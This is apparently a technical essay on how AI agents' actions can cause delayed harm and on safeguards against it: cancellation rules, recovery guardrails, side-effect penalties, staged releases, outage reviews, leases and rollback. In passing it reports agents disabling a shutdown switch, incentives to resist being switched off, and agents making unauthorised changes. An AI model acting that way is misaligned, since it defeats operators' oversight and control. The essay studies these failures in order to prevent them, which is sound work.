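Suppose an agent has scheduled a job that will cause harm with probability 0.3 if it runs, and the company's risk budget is 0.05. If the company assumes that halting the agent is always safe, it calculates a risk of 0 for stopping now. The true risk is 0.3, six times the budget, because the job will still run after the agent stops.

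Now suppose the agent must try to cancel the job before it halts, and the attempt succeeds 90% of the time. If it fails, the job runs as planned. The risk is

$$0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03,$$

which is within the budget. Any success rate above about 83% would be enough.

The 90% also has to come from data. If the success of the cancellation is the only uncertain quantity, Baheri and Wei's formula with $\delta = 0.05$ gives a certified risk of about 0.07 after 100 logged attempts, and it takes about 415 to bring the risk down to 0.05. A second attempt would reduce the risk to 0.003 if the two failed independently. But when a tool reports success and leaves the process running, as Claude Code's did in the tests by Li and colleagues, a second attempt will probably fail the same way. The log must therefore record whether the job stopped, not just what the tool reported.

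The company could instead count scheduling itself as the harm, and the shield would then forbid the agent to schedule any job of this type. This removes both problems with delay, because the harm happens at the moment of the call and nobody has to estimate what will happen in three weeks or how often cancellation works. However, the shield would also block the 70% of such jobs that would have done no damage. Since the method treats harm as permanent, cancelling a job would not count as an improvement. This option also does nothing about jobs that were pending before the session began.

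| Rule | Calculated risk | True risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting is always safe | 0 | 0.3 | The guarantee is false |
| The agent must try to cancel the job before halting | 0.03 | 0.03 | Useful jobs end with the session too, and the company needs data on cancellations |
| Scheduling counts as harm | 1 if the agent schedules the job, so the shield blocks it | 0 | The agent cannot use such jobs even during a session |

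Cancellation suits jobs that matter only while the agent is working, such as a program that watches a test run. A ban makes sense for jobs whose harm would be severe and hard to predict. Neither suits a nightly backup, which is useful because it continues after the session. For such a job, the company can name an administrator who must review it before it first runs. If the administrator cancels 90% of harmful jobs, the risk is again 0.03, and harmless jobs can continue. An expiry date would automatically end a forgotten job.

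A shield alone cannot guarantee the cancellation, because it can only block calls. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that no filter that must decide on each call before it happens can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without also blocking payments that an obedient agent would have confirmed. Once a payment has gone through, the filter cannot produce a missing confirmation. The rule "every temporary job is eventually cancelled" has the same form.

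A filter can enforce the narrower rule that the agent must not call HALT while a job is pending. But the agent may crash, run out of calls or lose its connection without ever calling HALT. A human who wants to stop a misbehaving agent also should not have to wait for it to cooperate. It is safer to have a separate program, like Lu's shutdown controller, cancel pending jobs however the session ends.

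### Recovery instead of refusal

Many guardrails for language models respond to danger by refusing to continue. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusing can itself cause an accident, for example if an agent stops giving commands while steering a car towards an obstacle. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with one that leads back to safety.

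The method starts with a number $\ell(s)$ that measures how far a state is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. It is negative after a failure. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the best possible behaviour would ever reach from there:

$$V(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \geq 0}\, \ell(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is a policy. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable. ReGuard does not see the true state and has to estimate this value from a text description.

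ReGuard learns the value of each action by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The same training produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value. While an agent works, ReGuard evaluates each action it proposes. If the value is positive, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the fallback policy chooses another. ReGuard needs only proposed actions from the agent, so one trained guardrail can protect different models.

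In the main experiment, language models steered a simulated car past two obstacles. The car moved at a constant speed and could not brake. When ReGuard, a model with 1 billion parameters, drove by itself, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison program with direct access to the car's exact position reached the goal in 85.2%.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three other models and compared it with a retrained version of Llama Guard, a guardrail that can only stop the agent. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended as soon as it intervened, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Its result relied on the same assumption as HALT, that nothing bad happens after the agent stops.

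Adding a good fallback policy to Llama Guard hardly helped. One fallback reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but it achieved little when Llama Guard triggered the takeover. Llama Guard had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a collision in the next step, and by then it was often too late to steer away. ReGuard learned when to intervene at the same time as it learned how to recover, so it usually intervened while its own fallback could still work.

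ReGuard has no formal guarantee. It also overestimated its fallback, approving 44% of the proposed actions from which it then failed to recover. Training requires a simulator that shows the real consequences. For the cleanup job, the simulator would have to cover at least 34 days to include the permanent loss.

Another experiment tested recovery through a person, with a language model playing a driver who received advice from ReGuard. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so it only had to persuade the driver. The advice reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to urgent warnings, the rate fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. The safety of an attended state therefore depends on how the attendant responds, and an alert about a pending job can fail even if it arrives in time and recommends the right action.

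ReGuard's safe states are safe only while a person or program is there to carry out the recovery. On the 1 March server, recovery means cancelling the job, so a guardrail that shuts down with the agent must cancel it before the session ends.

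## Comparing the future with and without an action

A filter can isolate the effect of one action by comparing two forecasts, one with the action and one without it. A single forecast of harm does not show whether the action causes it. For example, if a server will lose some files in April anyway, blocking the agent's next command won't save them.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used this idea to discourage *side effects*, which are changes that a task does not require. Their agent earns a reward $r$ for its task and pays a penalty at each step:

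$$r - \beta\, d(s_t, s'_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state, $s'_t$ is a *baseline state* that represents the world the agent should have left alone, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Ideally, a robot won't break a vase to cross a room a second faster, because the penalty exceeds the gain, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the task reward is larger than the penalty.

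### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. This baseline penalizes the agent for changes that other people cause. In a restaurant with a conveyor belt, the agent would take a customer's sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because eating it is irreversible.

Another option is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) draw the line between beneficial and detrimental results at a similar baseline, the value of the future in which nobody deploys the agent. However, penalizing an agent for differences from the inaction baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own work. Suppose the task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the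 agent is penalized for as long as the real vase stays whole. After collecting its reward for the rescue, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. The baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The actual world and the baseline both include all earlier actions, so the agent is penalized for each action only once and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

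### Why comparing the present is not enough

Now suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt itself, and the vase will fall off and break two steps later. A comparison of present states gives:

| Steps after the action | Actual vase | Vase if the agent had skipped its last action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intact, on the belt | Intact, off the belt |
| 1 | Intact, on the belt | Intact, on the belt |
| 2 | Broken | Broken |

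The agent is never penalized for the broken vase. Just after the action, the vase is intact both in the real world and in the baseline. By the time the real vase breaks, the baseline also has a vase on the belt, because it omits only the latest action and keeps the earlier one. The same thing would happen with the cleanup job. On 1 March the files exist with or without the job, and by 4 April the job is part of the baseline.

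### Following both futures

The remedy is to predict what follows from both the actual state and the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues do this with inaction rollouts, which predict what happens if the agent does nothing further. The vase breaks after two steps in the rollout from the actual state but stays whole in the rollout from the baseline state.

To compare whole futures, they give each state a value $V$ and take a weighted average along the rollout:

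$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V(s_{t+k}),$$

where $s_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ steps of inaction and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. The first term of the sum is $(1-\gamma)V(s_t)$, and the rest is $\gamma$ times the same average started one step later. With $f_0$ again standing for one step of inaction, this gives

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)V(s) + \gamma\, RV(f_0(s)).$$

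(The recursion printed in the paper also multiplies the second term by $1-\gamma$, which does not match the sum.)

Let $V$ be 1 while the vase can still be saved and 0 once it is broken, and let $\gamma = 0.99$. The rollout value is 0 once the vase is broken, 0.01 one step before the break, and $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0199$ two steps before. If the vase never goes on the belt, the value is 1. The agent is penalized for the difference, 0.9801, when it puts the vase on the belt.

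In practice nobody tells the agent that vases matter, so $V$ has to be more general. *Relative reachability* uses one value $V_x$ for every possible state $x$, which measures how easily the agent could get to $x$. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(RV_x(s'_t) - RV_x(s_t),\, 0\big).$$

Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty. Instead of reachable states, *Conservative Agency* uses *attainable utility*, which measures how well the agent could still achieve each of a set of other goals. It penalizes increases as well as decreases, partly so that an agent can't gain by avoiding its own shutdown.

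Both measures depend on what the agent could do if it started acting again. A pending harm therefore counts in full only once the agent could no longer prevent or repair it, which for the cleanup job is about 4 April.

### Discounting brings back a horizon

Turner and colleagues also used rollouts, but compared the two futures only at step 9. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this misses later effects. The comparison can also miss temporary effects, such as a website outage that starts at step 3 and ends at step 6.

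The weighted average has no cut-off, but its weights shrink. If a lasting harm begins after $k$ steps, its total weight is

$$(1-\gamma)\left(\gamma^k + \gamma^{k+1} + \dots\right) = \gamma^k.$$

| Lasting harm begins after | One comparison at step 9 | Average with $\gamma = 0.99$ | Average with $\gamma = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 100% | 98% | 99.98% |
| 10 steps | 0% | 90% | 99.9% |
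| 100 steps | 0% | 37% | 99% |
| 500 steps | 0% | 0.66% | 95% |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 100-point penalty for breaking something shrinks to 0.66 points if the break happens 500 steps later. A task reward of 1 point then outweighs the delayed damage. Chess programs pushed losses past the end of their search in the same way, but discounting makes the horizon gradual.

The weight also depends on the length of a step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the permanent loss of files after 34 days keeps 71% of its weight if a step is a day, but only 0.03% if a step is an hour. Raising $\gamma$ gives late harms more weight but leaves short ones with almost none. A harm that lasts a single step has a weight of at most $1-\gamma$, which is 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.01% at $\gamma = 0.9999$.

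### Tests in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested 24 combinations of baseline and measure in simple grid worlds. In the third world, Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way and should not push it into a corner, where it would be stuck. The results for relative reachability, in its standard discounted form, were:

| World | Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction with rollouts |
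|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the customer's dish | Mostly avoided | Occurred | Avoided | Avoided |
| Vase | Putting the rescued vase back | Avoided | Avoided | Occurred | Avoided |
| Box | Pushing the box into a corner | Occurred | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

Attainable utility with stepwise inaction also succeeded in all three worlds. A simpler measure, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, failed in Box with every baseline. Pushing the box in either direction is irreversible, so both moves received the maximum penalty.

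These results give little evidence that rollouts prevent delayed harm, because none of the three worlds tests whether they stop an agent from starting something that does damage later. In Sushi and Vase, an agent with no penalty already did well, so these two worlds mainly show which penalties *cause* bad behaviour. The researchers also chose $\beta$ separately for each penalty and world using a performance score that counted the side effect, so this method can't tune a penalty against a harm nobody has thought of.

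One world in *Conservative Agency* isolates a delay. The agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables the switch, which it should leave alone. A version that compared acting with doing nothing only one step ahead disabled the switch, because doing nothing for one step still leaves time to disable it on the next, so the two options look almost equally good. For the goal of staying on, the difference between them is 1, whereas a comparison with being switched off would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.996$. A version that used rollouts to step 9 left the switch alone, but the delay was only two steps and the planner had a perfect model of the world.

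### Larger environments

Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is possible only in very small worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment and concluded that reachability and attainable utility needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested attainable utility in SafeLife. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Its tasks have billions of possible states. The agent had to create or remove certain patterns without disturbing green ones. With a penalty based on a single automatically generated goal, it caused 28% to about 75% of the side effects of an agent without the penalty, depending on the task. In the task with randomly appearing cells,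 it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 11% more reward. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

These experiments support attainable utility but not rollouts, because the penalty compared each action with only one step of inaction. The score also compared the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there without the agent, so it left out any later damage.

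Work on language-model agents has compared actions with inaction, but without long rollouts. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) penalize an action when several overseers, such as smaller models, score it very differently from a cautious default like doing nothing.

Tests of these agents usually look for unauthorised changes instead. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models worked on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 15.2% of runs included a change the user had not authorised. This measures whether an agent exceeded its permission, not what happened afterwards. The nightly deletion job would pass if a user had authorised it. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also audits unrequested changes, but notes that its tasks cannot produce the changes that a single mistaken entry could trigger elsewhere.

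### Actions that the agent means to undo

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in the stepwise baseline. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized immediately. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Closing the door would not remove the penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

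Similarly, an agent that needs a deletion job in place for an hour would be penalized for the losses in April as soon as it schedules the job, and cancelling the job would not reverse the penalty. Under attainable utility, cancelling could even add to the penalty, because it makes the future different from what would happen if the agent did nothing.

The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. The designer should reward every state in which the vase is safe, not just the rescue, so that the agent doesn't also put the rescued vase back on the belt. In small grids, the paper's own penalty, computed exactly, avoided all side effects. In the largest grid, the exact computation ran out of memory, and a learned approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with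 three without a penalty.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider offsetting an unsolved problem and doubt that rewards can solve it. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks have no clear finished state, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

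Lindner and colleagues also object to assuming that the agent does nothing after the action, because the rollout then omits the steps the agent would take to finish what it started. If an agent takes a website offline for a ten-minute upgrade, the rollout shows the site down forever. They suggest using the agent's own policy in the rollout instead, though the forecast is then right only if the agent carries on as planned.

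It makes sense for a filter to use both forecasts. One follows the agent's plan to its end and then assumes inaction. The other assumes inaction immediately, and shows what somebody else would have to finish if the agent stopped early. The period of inaction in the first forecast is essential because, as the review *Low impact agency* (2023) points out, judging a plan only over its own length leaves out delayed effects that occur after it ends.

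### Harm in both futures

Doing nothing can itself be harmful. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, inaction at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in a 2018 paper that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but engineers would have to define such a default for each task.

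Krakovna and colleagues later replied that the baseline only has to represent what happens by default, not a safe course of action. That is a fair answer if the aim is to decide which harms the agent caused, but it works less well for preventing harm. Suppose two agents each schedule a job to delete the same files. The second agent receives no penalty, because the files will be deleted either way, and cancelling only one of the jobs would not save them.

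The forecasts must also include other people's reactions. If the model predicts that an administrator will notice the job and cancel it, the agent receives only a small penalty for scheduling it. But if the administrator is on holiday, the job runs and the files are lost.

Chance also complicates the comparison. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person who walks into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. A fair comparison has to use the same luck in both futures. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but it is unclear how to do it in the real world. In chaotic environments, even a small action changes many later details, so every action looks harmful. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, but they knew of no method that did so.

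### Testing a state with one rollout

To find out whether the state after an action is safe when unattended, a filter needs only the rollout from that state, and it doesn't matter who would be to blame for any harm. This test and the comparison of two futures can disagree:

| Action | Future with the action | Future without it | Does the action make things worse? | Safe when unattended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
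| Schedule the deletion job | Files lost for good from 4 April | Files kept | Yes | No |
| Correct a spelling mistake on a website whose certificate expires in 10 days | Browsers reject the site | Browsers reject the site | No | No |
| Cancel the deletion job | Files kept | Files lost for good from 4 April | No | Yes |

A rollout of $K$ steps covers only those $K$ steps, unless the world is deterministic and returns to exactly the same full state, in which case everything afterward repeats. A parked car does this at the first step. A server's state never repeats, because its clock advances and its logs grow, so someone would have to show separately that nothing still pending on the server can cause harm after the rollout ends.

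## Observation windows, automatic rollback and expiry

Companies that run large networks forecast whether a change will be safe, and they also test it on a few machines. They watch those machines for a set time and extend the change to more machines if nothing goes wrong. This is called *staged release*, and the set time is the *observation window*, $W$.

An observation window, like a horizon, covers a period of length $W$ after the action. It has no model error because the engineers watch the real system instead of a prediction, but they learn of a harm only after it has happened to somebody. The aim is to keep that first harm small and reverse it quickly.

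### How Amazon extends a change

Amazon's engineers call the window *bake time*. One of them, Clare Liguori, described the procedure in a 2020 article, which AWS (2021), the company's cloud division, later submitted to the US standards agency NIST. An automatic pipeline typically takes a change through these stages:

1. It installs the change on one machine, which handles at most 10% of the requests in its region, and waits at least an hour.
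2. It extends the change to the rest of that region, usually replacing at most a third of the machines at a time, and waits at least 12 hours. Amazon chooses a region with few requests for this stage.
3. It does the same in a busy region, where customers will probably use every part of the new code, and waits at least two to four hours.
4. It moves on to larger groups of regions, again waiting at least two to four hours after each group.

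The whole process takes four or five business days. If an alarm for errors, slow responses or overloaded machines goes off during that time, the pipeline automatically reinstalls the previous version. Some faults still need a person, so the pipeline doesn't start deployments at night or on weekends, and many teams also avoid Fridays.

The window can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a certain type, because an hour without errors is weak evidence if nobody used the new code. Even 100 requests may be too few. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 requests, and it takes about 3,000 requests to reduce that chance to 5%.

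### How many faults a window misses

If a fault first shows itself after a delay $D$, the window misses it when $D > W$. Suppose the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 hours, which means that a hidden fault is equally likely to appear in any given minute, however long it has been hidden. The share of faults that the window misses is then

$$P(D > W) = e^{-W/6},$$

with $W$ in hours. Now compare a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which very long delays are much more common. One example with the same mean of 6 hours is

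$$P(D > W) = \left(1 + \frac{W}{3}\right)^{-1.5}.$$

| Window | Missed, exponential delays | Missed, heavy-tailed delays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 85% | 65% |
| 12 hours | 14% | 8.9% |
| 24 hours | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 7 days | Less than one in a trillion | 0.23% |

In the first few hours, heavy-tailed faults are easier to catch than exponential ones because many of them appear almost at once, but the rest can stay hidden for a long time. An exponential fault that has not appeared after a week will take another 6 hours on average, while a heavy-tailed one will take another two weeks.

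Engineers rarely know which distribution of delays they face. Records of past incidents probably make delays look shorter than they are, because people can trace a failure to yesterday's change more easily than to one from last spring.

The table also shows that a short window gives only weak evidence that a change is safe. Suppose 5% of changes contain a fault whose delay is exponentially distributed. The chance that a change is faulty is still 4.3% after an hour without a visible failure, and falls to 0.1% after a day without one.

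Scheduled effects happen at a fixed time, so they follow neither curve. The cleanup job of 1 March first deletes a file after 20 days, so extending the window from 19 to 21 days raises the chance of observing the deletion from 0 to 100%.

A slow release gives some protection even after an observation window has closed. If a fault appears in Amazon's first region two days after the change arrived there, the 12-hour window will have closed, but engineers can still stop the change before it reaches every other region.

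### The Azure Front Door outage

Microsoft also had a staged release with automatic rollback, but both safeguards failed on 29 October 2025. Azure Front Door is a network of more than 210 sites that receives internet traffic for hundreds of thousands of customers and forwards it to their applications. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), Microsoft's own review, describes how the network handled changes to customers' settings.

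Customers expect such changes to take effect worldwide within 5 to 10 minutes. In that time, a protection system called ConfigShield took each change through several stages, starting with a few test sites. Each stage could begin only if errors and response times in the earlier stages stayed within strict limits. When a change had reached every site, the system saved the configuration as the "last known good" snapshot, which it would restore after a failure.

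Each server had a master process, which loaded new configurations, and several worker processes, which handled the traffic. An update went through five steps:

1. The master process loaded the new configuration.
2. The workers loaded it.
3. The workers used it for new requests and finished older requests with the old configuration.
4. The server reported that it was ready for the release to continue.
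5. The master process later cleared the old configuration from memory.

On 29 October, a sequence of customer changes, processed by two different versions of Microsoft's software, produced incompatible data. The data did no damage in the first four steps, but in the fifth they triggered a bug in the code that counts what is still using an old configuration. The master process crashed and took down all the workers on the server.

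By then every server had reported success. The configuration had spread around the world, and the system had saved it as the last known good snapshot.

Customers had trouble from 15:41 UTC until 00:05 the next day, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a status notice from one of the affected companies. According to InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage*, Microsoft blocked all further configuration changes at 17:30, began to deploy a "last known good" configuration at 17:40, and started recovering servers by hand at 18:45.

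InfoQ also quotes Microsoft's first explanation, that a software defect let the change bypass the safety checks. According to the more detailed December review, the change passed those checks. If that later account is right, working checks were not enough to catch the problem.

### A short window and a corrupted backup

The observation window at each stage was shorter than the delay before the crash. The worldwide rollout took 5 to 10 minutes, so each stage can have lasted only a few minutes, and the servers reported success before they had finished the update. More stages of the same kind would not have helped, because each one would have ended before the crash.

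The backup plan failed for the same reason. Front Door used one set of checks to decide whether to extend a configuration and whether to save it as the snapshot, so a fault that got past the checks defeated both safeguards. A predictive safety filter replaces its backup plan only with another plan that ends in the terminal safe set, whereas Front Door replaced its snapshot with a configuration that had only looked healthy for a few minutes. Returning to that snapshot would have loaded the bad data again.

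To recover from a fault with a delay of $D$, a system needs a copy older than $D$. It can keep several old copies, or wait before it declares a new one good. Amazon's rollback has an advantage because it reinstalls an earlier software package that nobody can alter, and a checksum reveals any damage to it.

Front Door lost another backup during the recovery. *Azure Front Door*, a March 2026 update by Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, explains that each server keeps a local store of configurations it has already translated into a fast format, which lets a crashed master process restart in about an hour. On 29 October a defect in the recovery process marked the store as invalid, so the servers spent about 4.5 hours translating hundreds of thousands of configurations again.

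An outage three weeks earlier had a different cause. On 7 October, ConfigShield correctly blocked faulty data produced by a customer's change. Two days later, engineers bypassed ConfigShield while cleaning up the stuck data by hand, and the data spread to sites mainly in Europe and Africa. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists as mistakes both skipping steps through manual emergency procedures and making rapid follow-on deployments that leave no time for observation.

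### Shortening the delay instead of lengthening the window

Microsoft added stages and lengthened the waits between them, so a change took about 45 minutes to spread worldwide. But its most useful fixes make the fault appear sooner. Servers now finish every step of an update before reporting success, and the company expects to detect any failure caused by incompatible data within 10 seconds at each stage.

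Each server also has a new process called the Food Taster, which handles no customer traffic. It loads every new configuration before the master process does, and if it crashes, the update stops. In a drill in January 2026, engineers gave it a faulty configuration. It crashed, the system halted the update within about 5 seconds, and customers noticed nothing. By March 2026 these safeguards had allowed Microsoft to cut the time for worldwide changes to about 20 minutes.

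Other repairs protect the backups. Engineers can now return to any earlier snapshot, not just the latest. The workers keep serving traffic if the master process crashes, and one customer's bad configuration no longer invalidates the whole local store. Microsoft also moved some of its own critical services to a separate group of servers that run on a day-old configuration. This leaves a day to observe each change before it reaches those services, but their configuration is always a day out of date.

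Engineers can force an effect early only if they know which step causes it and can run that step immediately. For example, they can clear old data from memory at any time, but they have to wait for next month's customer requests. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that some bugs stay hidden until a particular combination of traffic and settings triggers them.

### A fault that waited for a trigger

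Google's outage of June 2025 was of that kind. A policy with blank fields triggered faulty code two weeks after Google began releasing the code. The full report, which the ticketing company Ventrata reproduced as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), adds that the new code had no *feature flag*, a switch that lets engineers turn on a feature for a few projects at a time. Google writes that its engineers would have caught the fault in testing if the code had had a flag.

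The exponential and heavy-tailed curves do not apply to such a fault, because its delay depends on an event and not on the time since the release. The policy change was the one that needed an observation window, and it did not have one. If the policy had arrived in September, even a three-month window after the release would have missed the fault.

The engineers could still switch off the faulty part of the system with a "red button" they had built in. They found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched that part off everywhere within 40. Most regions then recovered, but in one of the largest, so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded a database. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

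The outage also took down the service that publishes Google's incident reports, and monitoring that some customers ran on Google's cloud. An observation window offers no protection if the monitoring fails along with the system it monitors.

Google promised to roll out such data gradually, with enough time to detect problems, and to keep new features in critical programs switched off by default. It also planned to let requests through when a quota check fails. That is a reasonable default for quotas, where the worst result is probably some excess use, but it would be dangerous for password checks.

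### Changes that revert unless somebody confirms them

Automatic rollback works only if an alarm goes off. Some older designs need no alarm because they undo a change or end a permission if nobody acts.

Network engineers have a practical reason to want this. An engineer who changes a router's settings from a distance can cut off their own connection to it, and then cannot correct the mistake. Enns, Björklund and colleagues (2011), in *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)*, a standard for managing network equipment, provide a "confirmed commit":

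1. The engineer sends the change. The device applies it and starts a timer, set to 10 minutes by default.
2. If the engineer sends a confirmation before the timer runs out, the change becomes permanent.
3. If no confirmation arrives, the device restores the previous settings.

By default, the device also restores the old state if the engineer's session ends before the confirmation. If an AI agent crashed halfway through a change, the device would return to that state without anyone's help.

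The design assumes that the old settings still work and that a harmful change will stop the engineer from confirming it. It is very good at catching a lost connection, which shows up immediately, but the engineer will still confirm a change that only causes trouble a month later. The device can also restore only its own settings. If the change opened a firewall for 10 minutes, somebody may have copied data through it, and closing the firewall does not undo the copying.

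### Permissions that expire

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) solved a related problem for computers that share files. A computer works faster if it keeps its own copy of a file, but the copy goes out of date when somebody changes the original. The file server therefore grants each computer a *lease*, which guarantees that for a limited time nobody will change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes and cannot give approval, the server only has to wait until the lease ends. The computer can renew its lease as long as it is running.

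The same idea works for an agent's permissions and scheduled jobs. A password that stops working after an hour limits what a forgotten program can do with it, even if nobody finds the program.

Leases depend on accurate clocks. If the server's clock runs fast, the server may end a lease while the computer still relies on it. Expiry also sets no effective limit on a program that renews its own permission every hour indefinitely.

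The greatest danger is that expiry itself does harm, as with the website certificate that an agent normally renews. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a larger example. The company had temporarily paused operating system updates for a group of network gateways. When the pause expired on 30 September 2026, many updates started within a short time. The restarting gateways all requested their configurations from control services that an earlier change had slowed down, and the services could not keep up. Customers in 33 regions had problems, some for almost six hours.

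In this case a restriction expired, which allowed activity instead of ending it. A company that sets an end date on something needs to know whether its expiry will increase or reduce risk. Microsoft's fix is to resume paused updates in stages.

The incident also repeated part of the Front Door failure. Some gateways counted as healthy before they had recovered their settings, so the update went on to their backup machines too early. This time the stored configurations were good, and after about 30 minutes of failed requests, the affected gateways loaded their own last known good copies and reconnected.

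### Deletion with a waiting period

A third design delays deletion after someone requests it. According to Amazon's documentation, its Key Management Service, which stores encryption keys, always requires a delay because deleting a key makes all data encrypted with it permanently unreadable. Customers must schedule the deletion with a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default), and they can cancel until the period ends.

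Nobody can use the key during the waiting period, so any program that still depends on it fails while the failure can still be reversed. Amazon suggests setting an alarm for attempts to use the key. People therefore discover some dependent programs that are not on any list. A recycle bin has the same effect if programs can no longer find the file in its usual place.

The design assumes that every person or program that needs the data will try to use them before the period ends. A program that runs every night will, but one that runs only at the end of the tax year may not. The data also stay in storage during the period, which is a problem if the deletion was meant to free up space or protect somebody's privacy.

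### Compensating for an action

Sometimes an action has to take effect immediately, and other actions build on it before anyone knows whether it was a mistake. Databases normally handle this with *transactions*, groups of changes that either all happen or all fail. But a transaction can block other users from the data it touches, which becomes impractical if the transaction lasts for hours.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, split such a task into short transactions $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$ and give each one except the last a compensating transaction $C_i$. The system guarantees that one of two things happens. Either the whole sequence $T_1, \dots, T_n$ runs, or it stops after some step $j$ and the system runs

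$$T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1,$$

which compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

Compensation reverses the effect of one action instead of restoring an old copy. If $T_1$ reserves a seat on a flight, $C_1$ cancels that reservation. It must not reset the number of free seats to its earlier value, because other passengers may have booked in the meantime.

Each compensation must work when it runs, which may be long after the action. It also does not reach people who have already used the action's result. Garcia-Molina and Salem's system does not try to notify transactions that read the data before the compensation. If an agent corrects a corrupted ledger on 2 April, a tax return filed from it on 31 March is still wrong. An agent can apologise for an email it sent by mistake, but the recipient has still read it.

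A saga also compensates only when a step fails or somebody stops the task. If every step succeeds but the result is harmful, nothing starts the compensation.

### Undo for AI agents

Several systems now give agents similar tools. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a group of language-model agents that repair failures in cloud services. Some agents detect a failure and look for its cause, and another tries to fix it. The system treats each attempted repair as a transaction. If the attempt leaves the service in a worse state, the system undoes it and tries something else. Chen and colleagues call this rule *transactional no-regression*.

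In two collections of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS repaired failures at a rate at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents. This supports undo for a reason largely separate from caution, because an agent that can reverse a bad repair can try more repairs. The guarantee depends on the undo operation restoring the earlier state faithfully and on a measure of the service's health taken at the end of the attempt. That observation window is short, so a repair that looks good when the attempt ends but does damage a week later counts as a success.

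*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) applies automatic rollback to single commands. Its prototype saves a snapshot of the file system before an agent's action and restores the snapshot if the action fails. In tests, the prototype reversed every failed action, and each transaction took about 14.5% longer. The snapshot covers only files on one machine, so restoring it can't reverse a request to an outside service.

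Undo features in commercial products can cover even less. In September 2025, Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code that let a user return a project to its state before an earlier request. The checkpoints covered changes Claude made with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by commands it ran, such as deleting or moving a file. The cleanup agent scheduled its job with a command, so restoring one of these checkpoints would have left the job scheduled.

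All of these systems make it easy to reverse a mistake that somebody notices soon. For harm that appears late, what matters is how long rollback remains possible and what triggers it.

### The cleanup job under each device

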